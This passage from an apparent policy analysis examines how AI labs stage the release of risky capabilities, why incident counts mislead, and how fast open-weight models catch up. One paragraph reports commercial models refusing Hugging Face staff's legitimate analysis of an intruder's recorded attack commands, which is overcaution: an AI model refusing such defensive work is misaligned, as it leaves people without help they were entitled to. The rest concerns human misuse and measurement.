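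Capabilities that a lab had finished but withheld are therefore more informative, because technical readiness can't explain why the lab held them back. OpenAI had a working voice cloner by late 2022 and made its preset voices with the same model, but gave the public only the presets. It also kept the largest GPT-2 back for nine months. Risk clearly influenced both decisions.

It did not produce a consistent order, though. There are at least three exceptions:

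- ChatGPT Plus subscribers got third-party plugins, some of which could act on outside services, eight weeks before they got the offline Code Interpreter.
- Anthropic released computer use four months before Claude Code, although an agent that can operate any program has more ways to cause harm than one built for programming.
- OpenAI has released agents that write software and spend money while still keeping voice cloning from the public.

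The last of these depends on how one compares the risk of a cloned voice with that of a hijacked agent, and the labs have no common scale for comparing them. OpenAI's framework would not provide a ranking either, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

Competition would explain the release dates well. In all seven cases that reached general access, another developer had already released something comparable. This is weak evidence that rivals caused the releases, because labs work on similar things at similar times. Voice cloning is also a counterexample, since ElevenLabs has sold it since 2023 and OpenAI has still not opened it to everyone.

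Of the eight cases, only the release of Mythos Preview clearly put defenders first. OpenAI partly did so with GPT-6 Astra, which it released first to customers of its cyber defence programme. Its earlier Trusted Access programme gave defenders fewer refusals but did not give them access before others. In the other cases, the first users were mostly researchers, artists, business partners or people willing to pay more.

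The Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai has since tried a short version of the same approach. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay.

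### Why a count of incidents can't settle the question

The obvious way to find out whether the order mattered is to count incidents before and after each release. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why this goes wrong. A raw count mixes together three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone records

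General access increases the number of uses, so a safer product can look more dangerous because total incidents rise. For example, if use grows tenfold and incidents per use fall by half, total incidents rise fivefold.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that Americans had 4 million conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve. The estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, but they show how misleading a raw count of incidents can be.

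The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help fill with news reports, has other gaps. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that journalists favour surprising or controversial events, and that people submit only a small fraction of those stories to the database, nearly all in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. Entries also vary greatly in how much they cover. The database records the January 2023 voice clones as a single incident with four reports, regardless of how many clips people made.

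The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and uses language models to pick out relevant events. It includes both actual harm and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. An article that appears more than four days after an event may become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

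The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries. Until it finishes, any difference between the counts for DALL·E's release and Sora's would partly reflect the change in method.

A lab's threat reports can draw on what users asked its model to do, which no journalist can see, but they cover only its own service. The number of cases a lab finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic built a new classifier after the extortion case of August 2025, so it would probably have found more cases afterwards even if the number of attackers had stayed the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures reflect investment in detection, and that the criteria may change over time. The disclosures also include harms that the company prevented, so a banned account does not necessarily mean an attack succeeded.

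### The FBI's 2025 figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes the largest set of numbers. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints labeled AI-related, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

These figures are almost no help in judging release order. The FBI breaks them down by type of crime and by victims' age but not by AI model, so nobody can assign a loss to ElevenLabs, ChatGPT or a downloaded model. It also doesn't relate them to release dates. OpenAI launched Operator, cloud Codex, a new image generator and the Sora app in 2025, and a single annual total can't separate their effects. The figures can't be compared with earlier years either, because the label appears to be new. In its three-year comparison for victims over 60, the FBI says it did not capture AI-related complaints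 in 2023 or 2024.

The total is also uncertain. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, or 71%. But people lost $8.6 billion to investment scams overall, and the FBI thinks many victims did not realise that AI might be involved. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) therefore calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right, although the total includes any complaint with AI-related information, so it may count some losses that AI did little to cause. A rise in 2026 could mean that criminals are using AI more or that victims are getting better at recognising it.

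Voice cloning accounts for a small part of the $893 million in losses the FBI can identify. People reported losing over $5 million to distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Even a perfect restriction on one company's voice cloner would not noticeably change the total.

### What a causal test would need

To measure the effect of release timing, a researcher would need to compare similar capabilities that differ mainly in their release dates. The researcher would also need usage figures to convert counts of abuse into rates, and would need to know which system each abuser used. Detection and reporting of abuse would have to stay the same throughout. The three cases with the most serious misuse only partly meet these requirements.

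| Requirement | Voice cloning | Image editing | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar capability, different dates | Yes, but with different safeguards | Yes, but with different safeguards | Only 18 days between offline and online Codex |
| Usage figures | Total audio from ElevenLabs, not clones | Good for Grok's posts on X, poor elsewhere | Little public data |
| Known system | Sometimes, as with the Biden call | Yes for Grok's posts on X | Yes, but mostly only to the lab |
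| Steady reporting | No | For a few weeks on X | No, since detection improved |

Grok's account on X comes closest, because its posts are public and researchers know which system made them. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the account's images showed people in minimal clothing in the last week of December, and under 10% did by 13–14 January. X had limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that X did not announce its ban on revealing edits of real people until 14 January. Most of the fall seems to have come before that announcement. The paywall, filters that X had not yet announced, or the public outcry could explain it.

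Some of the abuse may also have moved to Grok's website and app. This comparison is between weaker and stronger restrictions on a product already in use, so it can't show what would have happened if xAI had launched the feature six months later.

Comparing different companies' image tools has a similar problem. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL·E 2 on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for it. The two models came out only four months apart, and the companies also differed in their training data, filters and control of the weights. The comparison is good evidence that safeguards and control of the weights matter, but not that the release date does.

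Kamachee and colleagues also write that the abuse mostly targeted celebrities just after the release. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, then let people teach a model a new face from three to five photos. The harm to private individuals thus depended on later tools as well as on when Stability AI published its model.

CIR's *Grok'd* notes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly than Grok, and suggests that even basic safeguards help. But abuse of those products would be less visible anyway, because they don't post each picture under the victim's photo.

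Coding agents are even harder to assess because attackers don't report what they are doing and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, although the number of people scammers targeted would have been much more useful.

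A lab could run a better test itself. When OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2, it could have given a randomly chosen half of them face editing immediately and the other half three months later, then counted confirmed violations per thousand images in each group. Because this would have measured misuse only on DALL·E, it would have missed misuse by anyone who got tired of waiting and downloaded Stable Diffusion, and so would still have overstated the delay's benefit to the public.

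Nobody seems to have published such a test. One search of the preprint archive arXiv found no causal estimate of how release timing affects misuse, but it covered only papers from 2025 onwards, so an earlier study, or one published elsewhere, could exist. The search found theoretical models, including the game by Landolt and colleagues.

### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

A lab's delay can protect the public from a capability only until someone else offers it. Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can withdraw them. Several groups estimate the lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the best open one. They include the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, and the British AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Two other analyses are *How far behind are open models?*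 and *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | General ability | 2 to 3.5 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
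| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public tests. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that the cyber lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI found that the general lag had widened slightly.

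If open-weight models lag by six months, a lab that withholds a model for two years will delay similar capabilities by only about six months for people who can run open-weight models. The delay is shorter if a rival has already released a similar model, because open-weight developers may by then be close to matching it. Closed labs could also loosen their restrictions once an open-weight model matches theirs, since their policies let them take other developers' models into account.

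The ceiling could be higher if all the leading labs held back. Some developers improve their models through distillation, which means training them on the answers of a stronger public model, and they could not do that with a model nobody outside the lab can use. The estimates come from a period when labs released most of their best models, so they may understate how long the lag would be if the labs all delayed release.

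An open model that matches a closed one on average may also not match it on the dangerous task. The AI Security Institute warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict when open models would repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But an attacker may not need an equally capable model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

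Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 18 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. That is a serious obstacle for a lone criminal, though not for a government, and the criminal might have to rent access or wait for a smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models within a year.

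### Whom does a delay hold back?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a model around this difference between users. Each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at its own rate, λ per year. The share of the group that still lacks one after *t* years is

e^(−λt).

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. It is 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After a year, the restriction would still be holding back 50% of the defenders (e^(−0.70)) but only 39% of the attackers (e^(−0.95)).

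Casual abusers, by contrast, won't look for a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and a restriction stops nearly all of them. With voice cloning, for example, OpenAI's restraint probably prevented pranks and harassment but left organised fraudsters free to use other services. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if it does nothing about the most capable attackers. Its value depends on how much of the harm casual abusers would do, which probably varies a great deal between fake nude images and attacks on a power grid.

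Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found after the July break-in. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the commercial models they tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work on their own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

The same model gives the chance that a head start for defenders succeeds. They have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

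μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes defenders take between three months and a year on average, so μ is between 4 and 1 per year. For a nine-week head start, the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the chance is 46% for the fastest defenders and 15% for the slowest. It was probably higher for a company like Mozilla, which shipped 271 fixes in April. Fable 5's safeguards also extended the head start for everyone. A volunteer maintainer with a long queue of reports may have had less than a 15% chance.

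These rates are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who would attack only if the tool were easy to get.
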